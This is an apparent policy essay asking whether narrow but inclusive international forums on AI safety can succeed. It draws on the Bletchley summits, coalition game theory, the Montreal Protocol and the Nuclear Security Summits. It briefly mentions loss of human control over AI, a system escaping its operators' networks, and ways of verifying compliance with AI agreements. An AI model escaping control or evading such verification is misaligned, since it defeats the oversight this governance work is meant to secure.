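# Can Narrow, Inclusive International Forums on AI Safety and Security Succeed Where Broad Ones Stall?

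## The question, the terms and five tests of success

Governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in a growing number of international forums, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 group of large advanced economies and the wider G20. A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. These summits, with the reports, commitments and institutes that came out of them, make up the Bletchley process. Some of these meetings cover the whole subject, from jobs and child safety to energy use and poorer countries' access to the technology, while others cover only the dangers that the most capable systems pose.

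Some researchers and officials believe that a forum limited to AI safety and security, yet open to rival powers, can reach agreements that wider forums cannot. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series* that the summits should deal mainly with the most advanced systems, because top representatives cannot engage deeply with several workstreams at one meeting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, went further after Paris. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, he called for separate channels for safety and security alone. One of his reasons was that an American government hostile to broad regulation would probably object less to rules for the most advanced models than to rules that reach across society.

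That claim contains two predictions: that a shorter agenda makes agreement easier, and that rivals will come to such a forum at all. China has traditionally preferred the UN, but a body called CnAISDA now represents it in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets this as a sign that Beijing is willing to discuss the most capable systems outside the UN.

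### Scope and membership

A forum's scope is the range of subjects it deals with, and its membership is who takes part. The two are easily confused. In September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, contrasted the UN's wide remit with the G7 and G20, which he thought could serve as more focused forums, according to a report in the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The G7 has few members, but its scope is not narrow. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and AI infrastructure among the subjects raised at its Évian summit in June 2026.

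With scope and membership apart, there are four kinds of forum, and a real one exists for each.

| | Open membership | Restricted membership |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope** | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023: the risks of the most capable AI, with both the United States and China present | International Network of AI Safety Institutes: research on and testing of advanced AI, without China |
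| **Broad scope** | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026: everything from the AI divide to human rights, with all 193 member states | G7: many AI subjects among a few advanced economies |

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including states from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is much smaller. Its members, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European AI Office. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a possible compromise on China. Particular Chinese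 researchers, university centres and technical organisations could join as associates or observers, since Washington and its allies may object to admitting the Chinese government itself.

One event can fall into two cells. The Bletchley summit was open when it issued its general declaration, but restricted on its second day, when a smaller group met to discuss testing the next generation of models. For that meeting, the UK Government (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, but not China.

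An "open" forum can also choose its participants, as the British government did for Bletchley. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, score fifteen AI bodies and instruments for breadth of membership, from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. The UN dialogue gets 1.00, Bletchley 0.60, the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI 0.30 and the network of institutes 0.25. The scores are the coders' judgement, though the order is hard to dispute. The paper describes the whole field as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no single body above them. Fragmentation occurs when such institutions duplicate, contradict or compete with one another.

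An inclusive forum is open to rival powers and to states from every region, but a forum can include rivals without including every region. The core group that Velasco, Martinet and colleagues propose for talks on advanced AI has fifteen possible states plus the EU. It includes the United States and China but no African or Latin American state. The proposal offers other countries a second track on public benefits. Political scientists use the term "minilateral" for this kind of cooperation among the few states whose participation matters most. They contrast it with multilateralism, which *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) defines, following the political scientist John Ruggie, as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. Much of the argument for narrow forums requires only that rivals take part, and whether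 other countries will accept the result is a separate question.

### The terms

Frontier AI, which some sources call "advanced AI", means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A model at the frontier in 2023 may be ordinary three years later, so an agreement on frontier AI covers a changing set of systems unless its drafters specify a fixed technical measure. The Bletchley signatories also included some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, whereas Velasco's earlier definition covers only general-purpose systems.

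"Safety and security" here means preventing severe harm from the misuse of AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks, from the loss of human control over an AI system, and from the theft of models or tampering with them. The term does not cover bias, employment or unequal access. These may matter just as much, but a forum that deals with them has a broader scope.

The texts that forums produce differ in legal force. A declaration records shared views and intentions. A commitment is a promise by a state or company to do something specific, usually with no legal penalty for failing. A treaty binds states under international law once they consent to it, normally by ratification. Lawyers call treaties hard law and the rest soft law, and the state commitments that Natorski discusses are mostly soft law. A voluntary promise that names a task and a date can still be more precise than a treaty,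 which may be too vague to apply.

Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping to the rules. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence in another's compliance, typically by detecting violations. Rivals particularly need verification because, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a state that slows its own AI development while its competitor secretly continues puts itself at a disadvantage. A state that foresees this may refuse to limit itself.

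Baker and colleagues say inspectors would have to confirm that large computing facilities are used as their owners declare, and that nobody runs undeclared ones. Six kinds of evidence could help: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three, which rely on people, could give some assurance with little preparation. The chip features and external devices would probably need much more research before they could withstand a determined cheat. Even good detection would leave political questions open, such as how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what should happen after one of them catches a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, covers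 neither question.

### Why the risks cross borders, and who holds the capability

The Bletchley signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". A model trained in one country can help an attacker in a second country strike a third, and a thief can copy it across any border. A system that escapes its operators' control may not stay on their networks. One government's caution therefore only partly protects its citizens if developers elsewhere are careless.

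Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI essay points out that China, the United States and the United Kingdom all have far more digital infrastructure to defend than any criminal or terrorist group has, so none of these rivals gains from models that such groups can use to attack power grids or banks. They still may not cooperate, because each also wants the most capable systems for itself, and the knowledge that makes a model safer may also help a competitor build its own.

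AI capability is highly concentrated. A scientific panel set up by the UN, cited by Tanner and colleagues, estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, since a clever developer can do more with less. Still, these figures show why a small forum might be enough and why its membership matters so much. Without the United States, a group could cover at most a quarter of that computing power, while a group that included every country except China could cover about 85 per cent and still fail if its members refused to accept limits that China did not.

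### Five tests of success

The first test is whether states with frontier AI developers take part and sign, because agreement among other states changes little by itself. Bletchley passed because the United States and China both joined its declaration. A sign of failure came in September 2026, when 22 countries, not including the United States or China, adopted a declaration that AI should stay under human direction and control, according to InfoCom. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president and one of the declaration's organisers, hoped that both would join later. A signature alone is weak evidence. The United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, but its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any global governance of AI at the same meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

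The second test is whether the text is specific enough to check. Baker and colleagues suggest a rule that would pass, which requires developers to put a frontier model through named tests of how far it eases access to weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Outsiders could check whether those tests took place. By contrast, Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) describes the New Delhi declaration's "Trusted AI Commons" as a voluntary and non-binding platform for shared tools and benchmarks. An outsider could see whether the platform appears, but could not say that any one country had failed to build it. Some texts fall in between. Companies that signed a call for AI security in Paris on 9 November 2026 undertook to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but the French presidency's communiqué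 gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This test conflicts with the first one, because vaguer texts are easier for rivals to sign.

The parties then have to carry out what they promised. A visible product is the best sign of success. The Bletchley summit set up an expert panel to write a scientific report on AI safety, and delegates in Paris had the finished report fifteen months later. A promise fails when its deadline passes without a result or when the parties stop mentioning it. Some cases are too recent to judge. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet in operation by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Two months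 is not long in diplomacy, though two years would be.

Fourth, the work should survive a change of host or government. The British AI Safety Institute, set up under Rishi Sunak's government, is a fair example of work that has. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and in November 2026 another prime minister, Andy Burnham, was offering its expertise to other countries. A summit series fails this test when each host starts afresh and drops its predecessor's unfinished work. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, find that the AI summits still run this risk because they depend on agendas set by the host and on an improvised secretariat.

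The last test is whether states outside the group accept it. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues treat legitimacy as broad recognition that a forum is fair, representative and entitled to decide. It is a good sign when a new state signs a text that others wrote, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. It is a bad sign when outsiders object openly. VOA reports that when the United States and nine partners signed an agreement on AI supply chains in November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. She was answering a question about trade and security partners rather than a safety forum, but any forum that shut China out would invite the same objection. Outsiders can also build their own body, which is how Guey and colleagues interpret China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.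 In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

### What it means to stall

The case for narrow forums assumes that broad ones stall. Stalling could mean that the talks produce no text, that they produce a text without the key states, or that they produce a text too vague to check. The long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons come closest to producing no text, and Natorski cites scholars who describe the difficulty of reaching agreement there. The 2025 Paris summit produced a statement without key states, since neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. The New Delhi text had 88 signatories, including the United States and China, but it may be too vague to check.

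The premise that broad forums stall may be partly false. The United States signed in New Delhi, where the agenda was broad, after not signing in Paris, so breadth alone does not keep great powers away. If vagueness counts as stalling, it also counts against narrow forums. The Bletchley signatories resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, a pledge too vague for an inspector to tell when a country had fallen short.

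The comparison is harder still because the United States and the United Kingdom both changed governments between the Bletchley and Paris summits, while the summits' agenda was widening. The Atlantic Council mentions the changes of government alongside the loss of momentum on AI risk. It is impossible to tell from Paris alone whether the wider agenda or the new governments caused that loss.

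## What earlier treaties and small groups taught, to 2022

Paris is only one case, and older agreements on ozone, climate and nuclear material provide more. Economists and political scientists have worked on a theory of such agreements since the 1960s. Most of that theory concerns membership, and it broadly favours small groups. The work on scope mostly favours wide agendas, which counts against a forum on AI safety alone.

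### Why small groups find it easier to act

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson used public goods to explain why people with a common interest often fail to pursue it. A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not help pay for it. A factory owner who cuts pollution, for example, bears the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. Each member of a large group therefore tends to wait for the others to act. In a small group, a single member may gain enough to pay for the whole good, and the rest can then rely on that member.

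Olson argued that large groups could still act together through coercion or through a private reward that only contributors receive, which he called a selective incentive. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action*, a review written fifty years after the book, discusses a version in which a firm sells a private good and spends the profits on a public one. Treaties can use selective incentives too. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), point out that states will give something up to join an institution that can keep its benefits for members, as a military alliance usually can.

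A treaty's success often depends on far fewer countries than the problem affects. In *International Cooperation in a Post-Kyoto World*, an essay prompted by President George W. Bush's September 2007 climate summit of major economies, Mignone puts the number for a climate treaty at "perhaps 20 or fewer". On that view, Bush invited about the right countries, whatever the merits of his policy.

### When an agreement holds without a policeman

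There is no world government to punish a state that leaves a treaty, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looked for agreements that hold because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. One of his two models determines the number of signatories, the terms and the outsiders' behaviour together. The other treats the agreement as a game that countries repeat indefinitely.

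In an invented example, ten identical countries each decide how much effort to put into a shared problem. Each unit of effort by any country raises every country's payoff by 1. A country's own effort also lowers its payoff by half the square of that effort, so each extra unit lowers it by more than the last.

A country that considers only itself stops at 1 unit of effort, because any more would cost it more than it gains. Ten such countries produce 10 units in total, and each gets a benefit of 10 minus a cost of 0.5, or 9.5. If they instead choose what is best for all ten, each puts in 10 units. Total effort is then 100 units, and each country gets a benefit of 100 minus a cost of 50, or 50.

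Now suppose one country leaves. The remaining nine count only the benefits to their own group, so they drop to 9 units each, for a total of 81. The leaver adds 1 unit at a cost of 0.5 and gets 82 − 0.5 = 81.5. It gains 31.5 by leaving, and each of the other nine can make the same calculation.

To find out which groups hold together, let k be the number of members. Each member puts in k units, so the group produces k², and the 10 − k outsiders add 1 unit each. A member gets

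k² + (10 − k) − k²/2 = k²/2 − k + 10.

If it leaves, it faces a group of k − 1 and gets

(k − 1)² + (11 − k) − 1/2 = k² − 3k + 11.5.

It stays as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second. Subtracting one from the other and doubling gives k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, which is the same as

(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0.

This is true only for k from 1 to 3, so the largest stable group has three members.

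| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

When three countries form a group, the seven outside it get 15.5 each, more than each member gets, and none of them wants to join. Together the ten countries get about 12 per cent of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

The total number of countries cancels out of the condition, so with a hundred countries the largest stable group still has three members. But that group captures only about 0.1 per cent of the possible gain. This agrees with Barrett's general result from both of his models that, when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing agreement can improve little on what they would have done separately. The number three itself matters less, because other assumptions about costs and benefits give other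 group sizes.

### Unequal countries and penalties

Real countries differ, and this changes the result a good deal. Suppose that only three of the ten can make any effort, though all ten still benefit. The three agree on 3 units each and get 4.5 apiece, compared with 2.5 if they act separately. None of them gains by leaving, so the agreement is stable and includes every country that can do anything about the problem.

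That is the best theoretical case for a small group, and AI seems to fit it somewhat, because so much of the world's computing power is in the United States and China. But a small group can be stable and still do too little for everybody else. Here the three countries each put in only 3 units because they count only their own gains. The other seven would like them to put in 10 each, which is the best amount for all ten countries together.

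Unequal stakes cause a different problem. Suppose there are two countries, and the first gains 5 from each unit of effort while the second gains 1. Under the best joint plan, each puts in 6 units. Compared with acting separately, this leaves the first country 24.5 better off and the second 11.5 worse off. The second will refuse unless the first pays it more than 11.5 or gives it something of similar value on another issue.

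Penalties can also hold a group together. If every member imposes a penalty p on any country outside, a country that leaves a group of k loses p(k − 1) in penalties and otherwise gains half of (k − 1)(k − 3). Members stay as long as k is at most 3 + 2p, so a penalty of 3.5 from each member is enough to keep all ten inside.

This sum assumes that penalties cost nothing to impose, which is rarely true. A trade ban hurts exporters on both sides, so the threat of one may not be believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a new climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. He recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases. This is the closest the older literature comes to an argument for narrow scope, though the agreements would still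 be linked.

In the example, a country outside the group benefits from the members' efforts and does no harm, but a country outside an AI agreement might use the members' restraint to overtake them. Leaving would then be even more attractive than in the example's arithmetic, and one capable outsider could cause the whole agreement to collapse. Advocates of a small AI group should therefore be cautious.

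### Depth, and starting with a few

An agreement can also keep all its members by requiring very little of them. Such an agreement lacks depth, which *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Other researchers had found that states mostly comply with treaties, with little enforcement, and had concluded that good management was more important than punishment. Downs and colleagues largely accept the finding but reject the conclusion, because states often write treaties that require little of them, and a good compliance record may show only that the promises were easy to keep.

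In the ten-country example, a country's gain from leaving rises from 1.5 in a group of four to 31.5 in a group of ten, because members of larger groups have to do more. Shallow agreements need little enforcement because they require little of their members. Counting kept promises is therefore a poor way to judge an AI forum unless one also checks what the governments and companies had planned to do anyway.

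Climate negotiators had both problems. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, started from the political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that when every country must consent, the least willing one sets the level of ambition. Victor proposed involving only the most important countries, with strong incentives against defection. He also wanted fuller use of nonbinding instruments, regular reviews and high-level conferences alongside binding law. His model for this was North Sea cooperation, in which ministers promised in 1987 to cut certain pollutants by about half by 1995.

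Climate diplomats kept seeking universal agreement. After the disappointing Copenhagen conference of 2009, Victor again recommended smaller groups and more flexible legal instruments in *The New Politics of Climate Change*. But even in his best scenario, the world would warm enough to need huge spending on adaptation.

A small group can admit more members later, however. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) examines standards for admission and the order and speed in which an institution takes in new states. Suppose five states would accept cuts in pollution of 50, 40, 30, 10 and 5 per cent. If all five must agree on one figure at the outset, they get 5. The three keenest could instead start at 30 and admit the others when they are ready to accept that figure, perhaps because cleaner technology has become cheaper. The rules would then require larger cuts than all five would have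 agreed to at the outset.

This works only if the keenest states are also the ones that matter. A founding group of cautious countries with no frontier developers could write an excellent AI agreement that covered none of the developers it was meant for. Latecomers may also resent rules they did not help write, and more powerful states can more easily refuse to accept them.

### What a longer agenda can buy

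Koremenos and colleagues asked why states design institutions so differently. They assumed that states choose rules for their own advantage, and derived what they called conjectures about membership, scope, central organisation, control and flexibility. They did not expect all of these to apply to every case.

All three of their conjectures on scope point towards wider agendas. One applies to large and varied groups, in which countries care about different things and can trade concessions. Richer states with strong views on the environment, for instance, have often had to link it to development and technology to bring in poorer states whose participation they needed. Another applies when an agreement benefits some countries at the expense of others. In the two-country example above, the country that would lose 11.5 needs compensation, which another subject on the agenda may provide. The treaty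 against the spread of nuclear weapons similarly offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb.

Linking issues can also help with enforcement. Washington may find it easier to resist domestic pressure for tariffs on European wine if it expects Europe to retaliate against American beef. An AI safety forum with nothing else on its agenda gives its members fewer ways to retaliate like this.

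Linkage is useful, but Koremenos and colleagues give several reasons not to discuss everything together. Each extra subject takes time to negotiate and gives some country another chance to hold up the whole agreement until it gets what it wants, and a failure on one subject may spread to the others. States should therefore add subjects only until the next one would do about as much harm as good. It is unclear where that point lies for AI, but a subject that brings no concession from anyone whose consent is needed would be a good candidate to drop.

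Their conjectures on membership conflict when applied to the United States and China. They expect restricted membership, with a demanding entry requirement, when states are tempted to cheat or unsure what the others want, because only a state that means to cooperate would meet the requirement. But they expect wider membership when states worry about who gains more, because any gain for one of two rivals is a relative loss for the other, and adding members makes relative gains matter less. Washington and Beijing have reason for all these worries, so a closed two-country forum would ease some of them and aggravate the rest.

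### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone in the upper atmosphere shields living things from ultraviolet light. By the mid-1980s scientists had strong evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Barrett (1999) includes protecting the ozone layer among problems that resemble the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. A negotiator relying only on the ten-country example would have expected an agreement with very few members or weak terms.

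The first treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, was weak. It set up cooperation on research but limited no chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 covered five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons. It required developed countries to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998.

About two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened for signature. The Soviet Union signed in December, but China and India did not sign. The drafters required eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the protocol could not take effect without major consumers. It took effect on 1 January 1989. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold using a measure such as computing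 power, but a two-thirds share alone would not be enough because the United States could meet it without any other country.

Members also agreed to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. Koremenos and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to prevent free riding on CFC emissions by restricting membership, and they are right about the ozone layer itself, which protects everybody. The drafters got around this by adding a benefit they could withhold from non-members, which was access to members' markets. As in the arithmetic on penalties, each new member increased what a country lost by staying out.

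It took inducements as well as penalties to bring in the large developing countries. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, and in London in 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The subject remained narrow, but the bargain had grown to include money and technology, much as the theory of linkage would predict.

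The commitments became deeper as membership grew. If members failed to reach consensus, they could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the decision bound even those who had voted against it. The London meeting set 2000 as the end date for CFCs in developed countries, and the 1992 Copenhagen meeting brought it forward to 1996. By September 2009 every UN member state had joined. The protocol therefore passes all five tests, which is very unusual.

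It is less certain how much of this the treaty caused. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that countries would have made most of the early cuts in CFCs voluntarily. Downs and colleagues raise the same objection about shallow treaties. It is somewhat persuasive for the 1980s, less so for the later phase-outs, and hardly at all for China and India, which wanted money before they joined.

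Controlling CFCs was also easier than controlling AI in several ways. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Governments did not need CFCs to keep up with rival militaries. A company that gives up a dangerous AI capability may have nothing comparable to sell, and its government may want that capability for itself.

Narrow scope also caused problems. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as replacements, which do not destroy ozone but are potent greenhouse gases. Ozone and climate came under different treaties, and members corrected the mistake only with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, almost thirty years after the original protocol. A forum on AI safety and security could similarly worsen problems that it leaves to others.

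### The Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits are a closer precedent for the AI summits, since they too brought leaders together around one danger and produced promises instead of a treaty. They aimed to keep terrorists from getting nuclear material. Barack Obama hosted the first in Washington in April 2010, with 47 states. Later summits were held in Seoul in 2012 and The Hague in 2014, each with 53 states, and in Washington in 2016, with slightly fewer. The host governments chose the participants and left out Iran and North Korea.

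The membership was inclusive in the sense that matters most for security. Russia and China came to the first three summits, as did India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and have never signed the non-proliferation treaty. These states probably could not have agreed on disarmament, but the agenda left it out, so they could talk about locks, guards and smuggling.

Fifty countries were still far too many to agree on a deep common text, and the communiqués were fairly general. So the organisers asked each country to bring its own promises, which officials called "house gifts". From 2012, smaller groups of countries also brought joint promises, or "gift baskets". Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, and shipped out the last of it in March 2012. No country had to wait for the least willing participant, and an outsider could check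 whether the uranium had gone.

By 2016 the White House had counted more than 260 national commitments from the first three summits and said that participants had carried out nearly three-quarters of them. This is a good record, although governments chose what to promise and reported their own progress. Some probably promised projects they had already planned. The deadline of a summit with fifty other leaders can still speed up such projects, which has some value.

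The joint promises show the limits of the method. At The Hague, 35 countries promised to apply the recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, at home, but Russia and China were not among them. The summits also hardly touched military programmes, which held more than four-fifths of the world's weapon-usable nuclear material. That omission was much of what made the summits acceptable to nuclear powers.

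In late 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia said it would take no part in preparing the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, and it did not attend. It objected that a limited group of states was trying to steer organisations such as the IAEA. Any invitation-only forum can expect this objection, though the quarrel with the West over Ukraine surely contributed to Russia's decision. The summits' narrow agenda had excluded nuclear disarmament, but it could not shield them from the effects of a war.

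The summit series ended in 2016, as Obama's presidency was ending. Participants tried to keep the work going through a contact group of officials and action plans for the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two other bodies. An amendment that strengthened the main treaty on protecting nuclear material took effect that May, after years of pressure at the summits for governments to ratify it. But one of the bodies meant to carry on the work, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, was chaired jointly by the United States and Russia, and it suspended its official meetings in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

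The summits therefore did well at getting countries to make checkable promises and carry them out, but much less well at keeping a key rival involved and continuing without their founder. For AI, they suggest that focusing on one subject can bring rivals to a meeting, and that letting each country make its own promises can keep the least willing from holding back the rest. They give little reason for optimism about what happens when relations between those rivals collapse.

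### One central body or several forums?

In 2020, after the Montreal Protocol and the four nuclear summits, Cihon and colleagues asked whether AI should have one central institution. They define centralisation as the degree to which one global body is responsible for a set of AI issues. A central body could still have a narrow remit, such as advanced AI or the hardware it runs on, so the question involves both scope and membership.

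They give two main arguments for centralisation, political power and cost. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which suggests that a strong body can have influence well beyond its own subject. On cost, hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements mean hundreds of meetings and reports, and poorer countries and campaign groups cannot attend all the meetings. The cost argument matters especially for inclusive membership, because a government gains little from a seat in a forum if it cannot afford to send anyone.

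They argue against centralisation partly because large institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property, and this longer agenda may have contributed to the delay along with the larger number of parties.

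A central body can also be brittle, because companies know whom to lobby and a public failure could discredit later and better proposals. It also faces a choice between broad membership and deep commitments. Cihon and colleagues cite the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which negotiators diluted so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left anyway. They contrast this with the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a smaller US-led group that some researchers credit with obtaining voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

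Cihon and colleagues think forum shopping, in which a state picks the forum most likely to give it what it wants, could support either side of the argument. It usually helps the powerful. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, despite protests from developing states. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums when talks stalled, and got the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. By 2020 frustrated activists were threatening to do the same with the talks on autonomous weapons. The landmine treaty is a mixed precedent, since the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

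Coordination between forums is similarly uncertain. Separate bodies sometimes learn to work together, and many trade agreements were eventually combined in the WTO. But that took decades, and there may not be that much time to coordinate on AI.

A small group can stall just as a large one can if its most important member objects. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked the proposal in the G7 in 2019, and its sponsors took it to the OECD.

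Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a bad one, once established, might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended that somebody monitor it, perhaps the OECD's AI observatory or the board that coordinates the UN's agencies. The monitors would look for contradictory rules, deliberate cooperation between forums, and dangers that no forum had taken on. In 2020 they listed high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, among the dangers that international law did not clearly cover.

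## Bletchley Park, November 2023

By 2023 heads of government were discussing the dangers of very advanced AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China all stepped up their work on the safety of such systems, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, for a two-day summit on frontier AI. The summit was the first real trial of a forum with a narrow scope and an open membership.

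### The agenda and the guest list

The UK government limited the Bletchley summit's agenda to two dangers, misuse and loss of control (*AI Safety Summit*, 2023, introduction). It acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation as real risks, but left them to national governments and to forums already working on them, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

Officials also included some specialised systems in the summit's scope, since nobody could know whether the riskiest future AI would be general or specialised. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had complained in July that "frontier model" was an undefinable, moving target that excluded existing models from attention.

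The organisers planned for about 100 people. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained that the venue was small and that he wanted a tighter focus than a UN climate conference allows, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people came.

Companies were well represented at the summit. The UK government's attendee list has 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 companies and related organisations. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were also on the list. At the government's request, seven developers published their safety policies a few days before the summit, which gave delegates something concrete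 to discuss.

### The dispute over China

In September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China to the summit. HuffPost UK reported his argument that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Politicians were then arguing about alleged Chinese espionage in Parliament, and the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith wanted China kept out.

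Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation, writing that no reasonable person would expect China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, also quoted Bob Seely, a Conservative MP and critic of Beijing who broadly welcomed the invitation. Seely saw a risk that China would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started. Sunak defended the invitation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), arguing that a serious strategy must at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

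Truss's objection matters much less for a general declaration, which China would have had little to gain by breaking, than for a treaty that required significant sacrifices. In any case, the government planned a compromise in which Chinese officials would attend the first day and only "like-minded" countries the second.

### The two days

The first day opened with a plenary session and moved on to eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records the chairs' conclusions, which were fairly frank. The misuse group thought GPT-4 and similar models made attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers. The loss-of-control group thought current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could rule one out for future models. It also raised a possible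 pause in some aspects of frontier development. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the group on unpredictable advances, which wanted developers to test new models rigorously and in secure conditions.

The summit's agenda was mostly narrow, but one of the four risk roundtables dealt with AI's wider effects on society. That roundtable's participants described the systems already in use as an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

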